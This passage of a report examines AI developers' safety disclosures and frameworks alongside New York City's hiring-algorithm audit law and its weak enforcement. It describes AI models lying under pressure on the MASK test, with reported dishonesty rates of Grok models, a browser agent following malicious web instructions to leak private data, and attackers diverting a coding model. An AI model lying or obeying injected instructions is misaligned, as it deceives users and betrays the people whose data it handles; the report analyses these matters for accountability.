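Companies made more voluntary promises after 2023, including a safety pledge at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, but many still published little about their safety tests. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) recorded what developers had disclosed about 30 leading AI agents by December 31, 2025. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks, such as booking travel or writing software, with little human involvement. According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents and no data from third-party testing for 23.

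These figures cannot show whether disclosure improved after the White House audit. The index covers products rather than companies, includes developers that never signed the commitments, and is based on different questions. It also leaves out information about each agent's underlying model. Almost all the agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so a developer may have little to publish about its agent even when OpenAI, Anthropic or Google has published tests of the model.

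Leon Staufer, who led the work, considers tests of the model inadequate because dangerous behavior can also come from an agent's tools, memory and planning. For example, a browser agent might follow malicious instructions on a web page and send a user's private data to a stranger, which a chatbot with no access to the user's accounts could not do. Yet browser agents had the most gaps, with 64% of their safety information missing, compared with 43% for chat agents.

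Only four agents had their own system card, a report on a system's tests and safeguards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. They come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the three companies with the highest scores in the White House audit. Staufer said developers in general disclose much more about what their agents can do than about safety, and called this "a weaker form of safety washing".

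The researchers on the index did not test the agents' safety either, so they could not establish whether a published safeguard worked. But their method of recording missing evidence was more careful than assigning a score of 0. They entered "None found" when they found no public information and "None" only when they had confirmed that something did not exist. They found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries. Staufer and colleagues also sent their entries to the developers and gave them four weeks to make corrections. Developers of seven of the 30 agents responded, four of them with substantive comments.

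## New York City's law on hiring algorithms

New York City's Local Law 144 lets employers screen job applicants with certain kinds of software only after they have published the results of a bias audit. The companies in the White House audit, by contrast, could decide what to publish about their safeguards. The City Council passed Local Law 144 in November 2021, and after two delays, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it in July 2023.

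Employers can ignore a law like this, or obey it without hiring any more fairly, and the department can fail to enforce it. The evidence about the department is much stronger, because state auditors examined its procedures, while researchers have studied employers from outside.

### What employers have to do

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) applies to automated employment decision tools, which it defines as software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to produce a score, classification or recommendation, and is used to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring or promotion. The department's rule then narrowed the definition to cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

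Suppose two banks buy the same program for scoring résumés. In choosing whom to interview, one gives the score 40% of the weight and gives a written test and a recruiter's opinion 30% each. The other weights all three equally. The law covers the program at the first bank but not at the second, and each bank decides for itself whether the law applies. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) analyzes the 46 comments that the department received on the last draft of its rule. Civil society groups often asked the department to drop the words "substantially assist" because employers could use them to declare themselves exempt. Industry commenters wanted to keep the words, and the department kept them.

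An employer that uses a covered tool must have it audited every year by someone who had no part in developing, selling or using it. The auditor may not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. The audit must compare results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations such as Hispanic women, but it can leave out age and disability. It should normally use data on real applicants, which several employers with the same tool may pool. If too little of this data exists, the auditor may use test data and must explain where it came from.

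The employer then posts a summary on its careers page, with the date of the audit, the source of the data and the figures for each group. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also tell applicants who live in the city that it will use the tool and which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess. A general notice on the careers page is enough. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process, but the employer does not have to offer one.

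The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Every day of unlawful use is a separate violation, as is each failure to give notice. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, although the law does not make clear whether the city can fine an employer separately for each applicant.

### A ratio with no minimum

The main figure in the audit is the *impact ratio*, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a program selects 40 of 100 male applicants and 30 of 100 female applicants for an interview, the selection rates are 40% and 30%, and the impact ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75.

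Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method puts a group at a disadvantage. This four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb, and a ratio of 0.75 does not prove illegal discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio and does not require an employer to fix or stop using a tool with a low one. The employer in the example could publish a ratio of 0.75 two years in a row, change nothing, and comply with the law both times. One of the sample audits in the city's rule, for an imaginary program that scores applicants for "culture fit", lists a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women.

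The law therefore makes means-ends decoupling easy. It is meant to reduce bias in hiring, but it requires employers to have bias measured and to publish the results. Publication would lead to fairer hiring only if applicants avoided employers with poor ratios, vendors improved their products to protect their reputations, or someone used the figures in a discrimination case.

The required statistic can also fail to reflect bias. Many programs score applicants instead of selecting them, and for these the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above it, which gives a perfect ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, then 15% of the men and 5% of the women get an interview, a ratio of 0.33. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) criticize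 the required metrics because employers set their own cut-offs, which need not be the median.

### The search for audits

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students at Cornell University look for audits and notices as a job seeker would. The researchers drew 391 employers at random from a list mainly of companies that had hired Cornell graduates or offered many internships, so professional jobs were probably overrepresented. After an hour of training, the students spent up to 30 minutes per employer on its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. They did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices sent only to applicants. The researchers checked everything the students found, and Consumer Reports emailed the employers to ask what the search had missed.

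Of the 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. The rates were similar among the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, of which 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. Audits were also hard to recognize because careers pages carried privacy notices, diversity reports and pay audits as well. Fewer than a third of the documents that students identified as possible audits were audits under the law.

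The 95% of employers without a posted audit were not necessarily breaking the law. Some may not use hiring software, or may give its scores too little weight for the law to apply. Others may never have heard of the law, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have an audit that they keep private. The careers page looks the same in every case, so outsiders can count the employers that comply but cannot tell how many of the others the law applies to. Wright and colleagues call this *null compliance*.

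Twenty-six employers replied to Consumer Reports, and 23 of them said the law did not apply to them. Two sent an audit. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but chose not to use them for jobs in New York City, so the law had changed at least one company's practice. None of the 23 had to show anyone how it weighed its software's scores, and job seekers have no formal way to challenge an employer's judgment.

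Employers also have a reason to keep an unfavorable audit private. A published ratio below 0.8 could help a rejected applicant sue, and a discrimination case can cost far more than the city's fines. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues examined were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for the companion study by Groves and colleagues thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would score below that level. Several of these auditors had clients that paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. If those clients kept using the tool, they broke the law. This is the reverse of ceremonial compliance, because the clients had the tool measured but did not make the results public.

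### How auditors worked, and what they published

Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024. Most liked the aim of the law but thought it worked poorly. One called the law "the first pancake", which always comes out badly but has to be made before the others.

Auditors often had difficulty getting the data. Most employers rent their hiring software, and the vendor often controls the records an auditor needs, but the law puts no duty on vendors. Nondisclosure agreements made access harder, and one auditor had to be "kind of aggressive with the vendor" to get the data. The same auditor said the city gave almost no guidance on which records to use, so someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results".

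Some employers did not know the sex or race of their applicants. Auditors described guessing them from people's names, a practice that Groves and colleagues say the city's rules prohibit. One client assumed that half its applicants were women because about half the population is.

Auditors also disagreed about what independence required. Some sold clients advice on reducing bias along with the audit, but others thought independence ruled this out. Some employers had another department do their early audits, arguing that it was independent enough, although the city's rule excludes auditors who work for the employer. With so little guidance, auditors and their clients largely decided among themselves what the law meant, much as employers did in the process Edelman called legal endogeneity.

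The audits had some effect inside companies. One auditor said clients had begun to think about responsible AI and now had a single document describing their system, which let staff outside the technical team take part in decisions about it. Auditors sell audits and so have an interest in believing that audits help, but resistance from clients suggests that at least some of them learned something unwelcome. The auditor who had struggled with the vendor compared the process to the stages of grief, starting with a client insisting that it must have sent the wrong data.

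Gerchick and colleagues later collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They spent hundreds of hours searching and found 116 audits in 44 reports, posted by 31 organizations, some of them vendors. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier study, which found nine low ratios out of 386, because each audit contains many ratios and one low ratio is enough to include it in the 53%. Some employers and vendors therefore did publish unflattering results.

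About 16% of the reports used test data, some of it from a random-number generator. Random scores give every group roughly the same result however the tool treats real applicants, so an employer can post the required audit without learning anything about its hiring.

A much more common problem was missing information about applicants, which affected 83% of the audits. Suppose a program selects 40 of 100 men and 36 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.9, but also screens 25 people whose sex is unknown. If all 25 were women and the program rejected them all, the selection rate for women would be 36/125, or 28.8%, and the ratio would fall to 0.72. If all 25 were women and it selected them all, the ratio would rise to 1.22. Gerchick and colleagues made the same calculation for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. This is an extreme case, because the applicants with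 missing information are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed instead that these applicants resembled the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

Connecticut passed a law in 2026 that draws partly on New York's but does not require bias audits. According to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), employers there will have to start giving applicants and employees a detailed written notice in October 2027, and courts may consider evidence of anti-bias testing when someone sues.

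### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an audit of the department's enforcement from July 2023 through June 2025. The Comptroller concluded that enforcement was "ineffective", as quoted in DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The department relied mainly on complaints and received very few. To find out why, the Comptroller's auditors called 311, the city's hotline, and tried to complain about hiring software. Three-quarters of their calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the hotline sent many calls to other agencies and told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Their firm, DCI Consulting Group, sells bias audits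 under the law and so stands to gain from stricter enforcement, but its account agrees with those of the law firms.

Even a working hotline would reveal only some violations. Applicants who never receive a notice usually can't tell that a program rejected them, so the employers that ignore the law most completely are the least likely to attract complaints. A low number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers comply.

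The department carried out one review of its own, which covered 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. Nobody had fully investigated these, and one company could account for several, but the difference is too large to be explained by a few borderline judgments.

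The department chose the 32 companies from lists that Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had made of companies with published audits. Its review therefore covered only companies that had at least tried to comply, and could not show whether employers without a posted audit were using a covered tool illegally. The department, unlike the Cornell students, could have tried to find out. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gave the department no power to start investigations itself, but the Comptroller's auditors concluded that it could act without a complaint and rarely did.

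The department also had an "Enforcement Workbook" for reviewing cases and an arrangement with the city's Office of Technology and Innovation for technical help. According to DLA Piper, staff used neither when they decided whether a company had broken the law. This is policy-practice decoupling by the enforcing agency, and it would exist even if every employer in the city obeyed the law. The auditors could interview staff and read internal documents, so they did not have to infer the decoupling from missing web pages.

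The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, including clear instructions for complaints, staff training, central records, regular use of the technical office, and a search for violations that did not depend on complaints. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. Limited resources plausibly explain why it did not investigate thousands of employers, but they explain less well why staff did not use a workbook they already had. The department was also unlikely to see widespread non-compliance when most test complaints were misdirected and its own review had missed nearly everything the auditors found.

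The agency agreed to adopt ten of the recommendations in full and one in part. For example, it promised to monitor whether companies renew their audits each year, and to use interviews and software demonstrations in its investigations. But Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had identified, although it might review some of them.

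### Enforcement in 2026

Sam Levine, who had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner early in the year. By November, Mayor Zohran Mamdani had expanded the department's budget and staff, and it had a new Research and Analytics Division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools. In a fall speech, Levine also emphasized enforcing existing laws on AI, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026).

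These changes address the lack of resources the department had cited, but they do not show that it is enforcing Local Law 144. Levine's priorities also include pricing, subscriptions and customer service, and the new staff could spend most of their time on those. In August, the Washington Legal Foundation still described enforcement of the hiring law as quiet, and wrote that it could tighten quickly if the department carried out the Comptroller's recommendations. Better evidence of enforcement would be the number of employers the department has asked to explain why they consider their software exempt, and the number it has fined.

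New York City's *Local Law 25 of 2026* requires a study and a published report on how algorithmic tools, including automated employment decision tools, affect employees. If the study established how many employers use covered tools, it could help with the problem Wright and colleagues ran into, because the city could compare that number with the audits employers have posted.

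## The Seoul pledge and the safety frameworks of xAI, Google and Anthropic

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies promised to write their own safety rules and follow them, unlike employers in New York, who have to follow a hiring law that the city wrote. Sixteen companies signed at first, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, according to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*. Four more joined later.

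Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. According to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, the framework had to state the thresholds at which the company would consider a risk "intolerable" unless mitigated, and the steps the company would take to stay below them. Each company would set its own thresholds, but one that could not stay below them would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. None of the eight White House commitments had required a company to withhold a model.

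Outsiders can easily check whether a company has published a safety framework. By December 2025, twelve of the 20 signatories of the Seoul pledge had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Mistral, Inflection and Zhipu were among those that had not. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had proposed such frameworks in 2023.

xAI, which makes the Grok models, published a draft in February 2025, in time for the French summit. In xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025), the threshold for a test of virology skills was "X% (e.g. 15%)", and the company intended to choose its tests and set the thresholds in a future version. This was a scaffolded control, with a table and a column for the limit but no limit. The full version followed in August, about six months late.

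### What a safety framework contains

A complete framework connects a threshold, a test, a safeguard and a decision to stop. In version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, a model reached one threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To test for such a threshold, a company can give novices a relevant task and measure how much the model helps them. If the model has reached the threshold, the company has to add safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests and tighter security for the model's weights. If these are not ready, the company has to stop.

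The test has to bring out everything the model can do. A model that refuses to answer a question about a virus may still be able to answer it, and a thief who copied the weights could remove the refusals. A company that treats refusals as inability will rate its model's capabilities too low.

METR compared the twelve frameworks and found that many lacked one or more of these parts:

| Element | Frameworks that include it |
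|---|---|
| Safeguards for released models | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| When or how often to test | 9 |
| Conditions for not releasing a model | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests that bring out a model's full ability | 7 |

Cohere, one of the original signatories, promised in Seoul to halt release and development if necessary, but its framework had no conditions for halting either. These counts show only whether a framework covers a subject, so a firm promise to stop and a sentence about possibly considering a pause can both count as conditions for halting.

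### Grading the documents

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades the same twelve frameworks on how much they commit companies to do. The researchers, who did the work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, revised the results in 2026. They drew up 65 criteria from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them and governing the process.

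Scores on each criterion ranged from 0%, for a framework that did not mention it, to 100%, for one that met it in an exemplary way. Wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than "we will". Two researchers first scored the frameworks, two others reviewed the scores, and they published their reasons for all 780.

The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, OpenAI had 33%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The overall score is the average of the scores in the four areas, which for xAI were 22%, 21%, 5% (for treating risks) and 16%.

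Low scores were to be expected, because Stelling and colleagues chose an aspirational standard from industries with decades of experience. They therefore also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best provision that any of the twelve companies had written for each criterion. This "peer ceiling" is 51% in the study's summary and 54% in its revised results. The whole difference comes from risk analysis, where the ceiling is 28% in the summary and 39% in the results. The higher figure is more plausible, since OpenAI alone scored 28% there and the best provisions of twelve companies should normally score higher than those of one.

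Either figure is about three times the median, so companies can't blame all of their low scores on immature science when other companies have already written stronger commitments. But writing a commitment is easier than carrying it out. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score went to a company outside the five the researchers considered leading developers. Naver, a South Korean company, scored 90% for giving final decisions to its board or a risk committee, but only 10% overall. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies with less capable models may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to implement them.

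The researchers graded only the text of the frameworks, so a company's actual practice can be better or worse than its score, as in the White House audit. They did not judge whether thresholds were set at the right level, so a company could earn points for a clear threshold that was far too high. They scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which version 3.0 replaced in February 2026. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates that came third with 24%.

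### Grading conduct as well

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers what companies do as well as what they write. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies for 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts graded the domains they knew about and chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades for each domain and then averaged the domain grades.

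Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, or 2.66 on a scale that goes up to 4.3. OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01. The institute lists OpenAI's grade as a C in its table and a C+ in its text. A C+ starts at 2.3, so the table appears to be right. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The domains differ in how far they depend on documents:

| Domain | What the experts graded | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | xAI |
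|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | Text | B- | C | D |
| Risk assessment | Conduct: tests the company carried out | C+ | C+ | D- |
| Current harms | Mostly conduct: test results and incidents | B- | C | F |
| Existential safety | Both: published plans, research and monitoring | D+ | D | F |
| Governance and accountability | Both: company structure, policies and track record | B | C- | F |
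| Information sharing | Mostly conduct: what the company published, signed or reported | B+ | B- | D |

The institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence to grade safety frameworks, so the grades do not independently confirm Stelling and colleagues' results. However, the institute's own experts did the grading, and they put Google DeepMind slightly ahead of Meta, whereas Stelling and colleagues had put Meta one point ahead.

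Even the grades for conduct are based largely on what companies published about themselves. The institute acknowledges that it could not verify their claims and had to assume official reports were truthful. It had better evidence on current harms, where it could use outside test results, lawsuits and news reports.

The index's whistleblowing indicators compare policy with practice most directly. Meta's written policy scored reasonably well, but the experts lowered Meta's grade because the company had enforced an agreement that barred someone from criticizing it, and had suppressed dissent in other cases. They also found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba did not match their policies.

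Companies have some reason to object to the grades. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risks, and that several of its experts share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalizes companies that release their weights and let customers add their own safeguards. Mistral and xAI were among four companies that did not answer the institute's survey, so the experts had less information about them.

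### xAI's limit on lying

Most frameworks describe their thresholds in words such as "significantly" or "severe", so an outsider can seldom show that a company has crossed one. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (August 20, 2025) used a number. Its condition for releasing a system was "maintaining a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK".

MASK is a set of 1,000 questions that measure whether a model lies under pressure. The tester puts the model in a situation where lying would be useful, such as answering a journalist on behalf of a company whose product failed a safety test. The tester then asks about the same fact in a neutral setting to find out what the model believes, and compares the two answers. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) defines the dishonesty rate as the share of questions on which the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it, so a factual error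 alone does not count as lying. Grok 4's rate was 43%.

xAI published that result on the same day as the limit, so it probably knew when it set the limit that its main model would pass. Six days later it published the results for a new model for writing software. According to xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), this model had a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. Customers could use it through xAI's own interface for businesses and through other companies.

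In the card, xAI acknowledged that the rate was higher than Grok 4's and suggested that this was partly because its safety training taught the model to answer every request that did not show clear criminal intent. It argued that the result did "not currently pose serious concerns" because the model was for coding and the company did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant. But xAI also acknowledged that the model "can be used as a general-purpose chat model". The card does not mention the 50% limit.

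The Midas Project, a group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and violations of them, counted this as a broken rule. Gallagher wrote for the group, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, that the framework did not allow xAI to deploy a model above the limit, and that xAI justified itself by saying the limit did not apply to a coding model. xAI's documents support the main charge, but both statements are a little too strong. In the card, xAI argued that the result was not worrying, rather than that the limit did not apply, which leaves open whether anyone had compared the result with the limit.

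In the framework's last section, xAI also made an exception for types of release that might do enough good to justify the risks a benchmark had revealed. The company could have invoked this exception for a coding model, but it did not weigh benefits against risks in the card.

xAI's argument about coding has some merit. Many MASK questions put a model in situations that a programmer's assistant would rarely face, and Grok Code Fast 1 was weaker than Grok 4 on every test of dangerous knowledge and skills that xAI ran. But Gallagher replied that loss of control is arguably a greater risk when a model acts by itself, as coding agents do. A programmer who asks whether the tests passed also needs an honest answer. xAI's other results give a further reason for caution. In a test where attackers try to divert a model from its task, they succeeded 26.9% of the time against Grok Code Fast 1 and 2%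 of the time against Grok 4.

xAI set a limit and tested its model against it, but released the model even though the result exceeded the limit. The Future of Life Institute's experts found more generally that xAI had no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to a decision about deployment. Outsiders could see this policy-practice decoupling only because xAI had chosen a numerical limit and published the test result. A company that had a vaguer rule or kept its results private could have released the same model without anyone noticing the decoupling.

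The limit may also have done little for safety when xAI met it. The framework uses MASK to measure the risk that people lose control of an AI system, but *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique on LessWrong, argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic forms of that risk. A model that contradicts its beliefs on 49% of the questions would pass, and xAI's later models came close to that. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning* reports 47% for Grok 4 Fast, and Gallagher reports 49% for Grok 4.1 Thinking. She calls the 49% an honesty rate but probably means dishonesty, since she places it just below the limit. If the critique is right, even perfect compliance would have been means-ends decoupling.

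xAI could have added an exemption for coding models when it next revised the framework. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which it wrote in December to comply with a California law, kept the limit in the same words and added no exemption. By April 2026, according to xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), the company was using a modified version of the MASK questions, which makes new results harder to compare with the old ones.

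xAI's next framework, the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), took effect on June 30. Its sections on loss of control and on accepting risk no longer contain a MASK limit. Instead, the company reviews risk tiers and makes "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". This version is more thorough in some respects. For example, it promises a full risk assessment at least once a year and requires evaluation before public release. But an outsider who knew a model's dishonesty rate could no longer use that rate to show that xAI had broken its own rule.

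### Google's Deep Think update

On February 12, 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons for longer. The new version solved 84.6% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. According to Gallagher, Google's Frontier Safety Framework requires a new evaluation when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

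The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's evaluations applied. When the group asked again, the spokesperson added that Google had also run further safety tests, which showed the model was "safe to launch". A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher concluded that the new Deep Think had probably been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and that people had used an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google cited tests of its predecessor.

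Whether the update needed a new evaluation depends on the meaning of "material", which the quoted rule does not quantify. An increase from 31.1% to 84.6% looks material on any ordinary reading. However, Gallagher compares the new Deep Think with Gemini 3 Pro, not with the previous version of Deep Think, so some of the increase may come from the longer reasoning. Puzzle scores also do not measure whether a model can help someone build a weapon, although a model that reasons much better might be able to.

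Google's first reply does not settle the question either, because the rule as quoted covers updates and so can apply even if the underlying model is unchanged. More time to reason or better tools can make a model more capable without changing its weights. If the underlying model had changed, the first reply was also factually wrong, but the timing of the Gemini 3.1 Pro release is only circumstantial evidence that it had.

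The second reply may mean that Google complied. The quoted rule requires the company to evaluate an update, whereas the Midas Project had asked about publication. If Google tested the new version against its thresholds before February 12, it followed the rule but did not show that it had. A routine check for harmful answers would probably not have been enough. A dated report identifying the exact model and the dangerous capabilities tested would show whether Google complied.

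Google's case is therefore a much weaker example of decoupling than that of xAI, whose own documents contain both the limit and the result that exceeded it. It resembles the New York careers pages, where an employer without a posted audit might be breaking the law or might be exempt. Google decided for itself whether the rule applied and ran the tests it thought necessary, and outsiders had to rely on a spokesperson.

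### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had publicly promised that it would train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe only if it had measures to keep the risk acceptable. If a model reached a threshold before the required safeguards were ready, the company would normally have to pause. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, removed this commitment. According to the Future of Life Institute's experts, the company now only promises to consider a pause, depending on what competitors do.

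Anthropic's old commitment to add the safeguard or pause had an exception that Gallagher's summary leaves out. Stelling and colleagues quote a provision of version 2.2 that applied if a competitor went ahead without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" in that case, because its own model would add little to the total risk. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger publicly and press the American government to regulate. Version 3.0 extended this exception.

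Anthropic gave two main reasons for the change. The first came from Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design the original policy. Gallagher quotes him as saying that the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". The company tests its own models, and the results are often ambiguous. Suppose a small trial finds that novices who use a new model do somewhat better on a laboratory task than novices who don't. Everyone interpreting the trial knows that if the company decides the model has reached the threshold, it may have to stop work for months while its competitors keep selling their models, whereas it can release the model next week if it decides the model falls just short.

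A company under such pressure could run every test, write every report and never find that a model had reached the threshold, and so appear to follow its policy perfectly. Karnofsky said he did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions. He was defending his own company, so this is not strong evidence that its decisions were sound. His admission that the pressure existed is more credible, because it does not flatter the company.

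The second reason was competition. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". If Anthropic paused and nobody else did, the world would soon have equally dangerous models anyway, and the company would have less money for safety research and less influence over its competitors. This argument depends on how much Anthropic's own models add to the danger and whether others would follow a pause, both of which are hard to estimate.

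The critics Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted this outcome in July 2024. They argued that companies would discard policies like Anthropic's once they became inconvenient, because investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate limits on their returns. On this view, Kaplan is right about the pressure, but the original promise should never have reassured anyone.

The Future of Life Institute's experts were more concerned about the effect on other companies. One wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened their commitments to pause, and the experts warned of a race to the bottom if every company may relax its rules when another does. Stelling and colleagues raise the same concern about thresholds set relative to what competitors already offer, since one company's lower standard then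 lowers the standard for the rest. They also cite the Frontier Model Forum's opposing argument that a fixed threshold puts careful companies at a disadvantage.

Gallagher accepts much of Anthropic's diagnosis but draws a different conclusion. She argues that the policy failed because it applied to Anthropic alone, not because its requirements were wrong. If a company is under pressure to misjudge its own tests, someone else should judge them, and every developer should have to meet the same standard. She also points out that an auditor could add little if the company wrote itself an easy standard. Anthropic could not have created such a system alone, but it could have handed the decision about its thresholds to outsiders and kept the promise to pause.

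Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have since said they would support slowing down or pausing together. According to the Future of Life Institute, these offers would take effect only if several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms each could verify. No company has promised to go first, and the proposals do not define what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

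### Whether rewriting a policy cures decoupling

Suppose a factory promises to inspect its boilers every year but does so every three years. It can start inspecting yearly, which would be recoupling, or it can change the promise to three years. Either step ends the decoupling by making policy and practice agree, but only yearly inspections make the boilers safer. The revised promise is at least accurate, which lets customers, insurers and regulators decide whether three years is good enough.

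It is unclear whether Anthropic had a gap between policy and practice to close. If Karnofsky is right that its decisions were reasonable, its practice had not departed from the policy, and the company withdrew a promise it expected to be too burdensome. In Meyer and Rowan's terms, this would be refusing a rule and accepting the loss of support. Anthropic seems to have lost little support. The Future of Life Institute's experts criticized the change and told Anthropic to reverse it, but they still judged its framework the most detailed of the nine companies' and gave it the highest grade. If instead the pressure had already influenced how staff interpreted test results, the old policy was decoupled from practice in a way outsiders could not see, and removing the commitment also removed a reason to misjudge the tests.

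The drawback is that an honest finding that a model has reached a threshold could stop the company under the old policy, but may now lead only to a report and a discussion. Anthropic's reasoning would gain support if the company now reported dangerous capabilities earlier, or agreed with outside testers about them more often. If its findings stayed the same, Anthropic would have given up the commitment without making its tests more reliable.

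Other revisions have made gaps harder to detect instead of closing them. Stelling and colleagues compared versions 2.0 and 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework. Version 2.0 included a threshold for models that speed up AI research, with a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. Version 3.0 refers only to substantial acceleration from "historical rates". The company also replaced the names of the three internal councils that oversaw the framework with the phrase "appropriate governance function". It had said that it would update its safety arguments through further testing, but in version 3.0 it wrote that it may do so "if deemed necessary".

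xAI made similar changes between its February draft and its August 2025 framework. It dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards, and a promise to notify the police immediately of certain threats became a statement that it may notify them. The removal of the MASK limit in 2026 continued in the same direction. If a policy is loose enough, a company can hardly break it, and decoupling in the strict sense disappears. The risk that the policy was supposed to reduce remains.

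A company can loosen a rule without retreating on safety. It may learn that a threshold measured the wrong thing, as critics said of MASK, or may strengthen its internal controls while publishing less about them. Stelling and colleagues recommend that companies publish a log of changes with the reason for each, so that outsiders can tell whether a company has corrected a mistake or lowered its standards. They cite Anthropic's version 3.0 as evidence that this is feasible, because the company explained at length why it had dropped the commitment, which allowed critics to dispute its reasons. They found no clear justification for the changes at Google DeepMind and xAI in 2025.

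A company can rewrite its own framework, but it made the Seoul pledge to governments. It promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if the model's risks stay above a threshold, which is hard to reconcile with a framework that makes a pause depend on what competitors do. But the pledge let companies set their own thresholds, so a company that wants to release a dangerous model can raise its threshold and still claim to have kept the pledge.

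## OpenAI and California's law on following one's own safety framework

In August 2025, xAI released a model that exceeded the company's own limit on dishonesty. At the time, no American law specifically required xAI to follow its safety framework. Since January 2026, California has been able to sue a large AI developer that breaks its own published rules. Within six weeks, the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of breaking its rules.

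### What SB 53 requires

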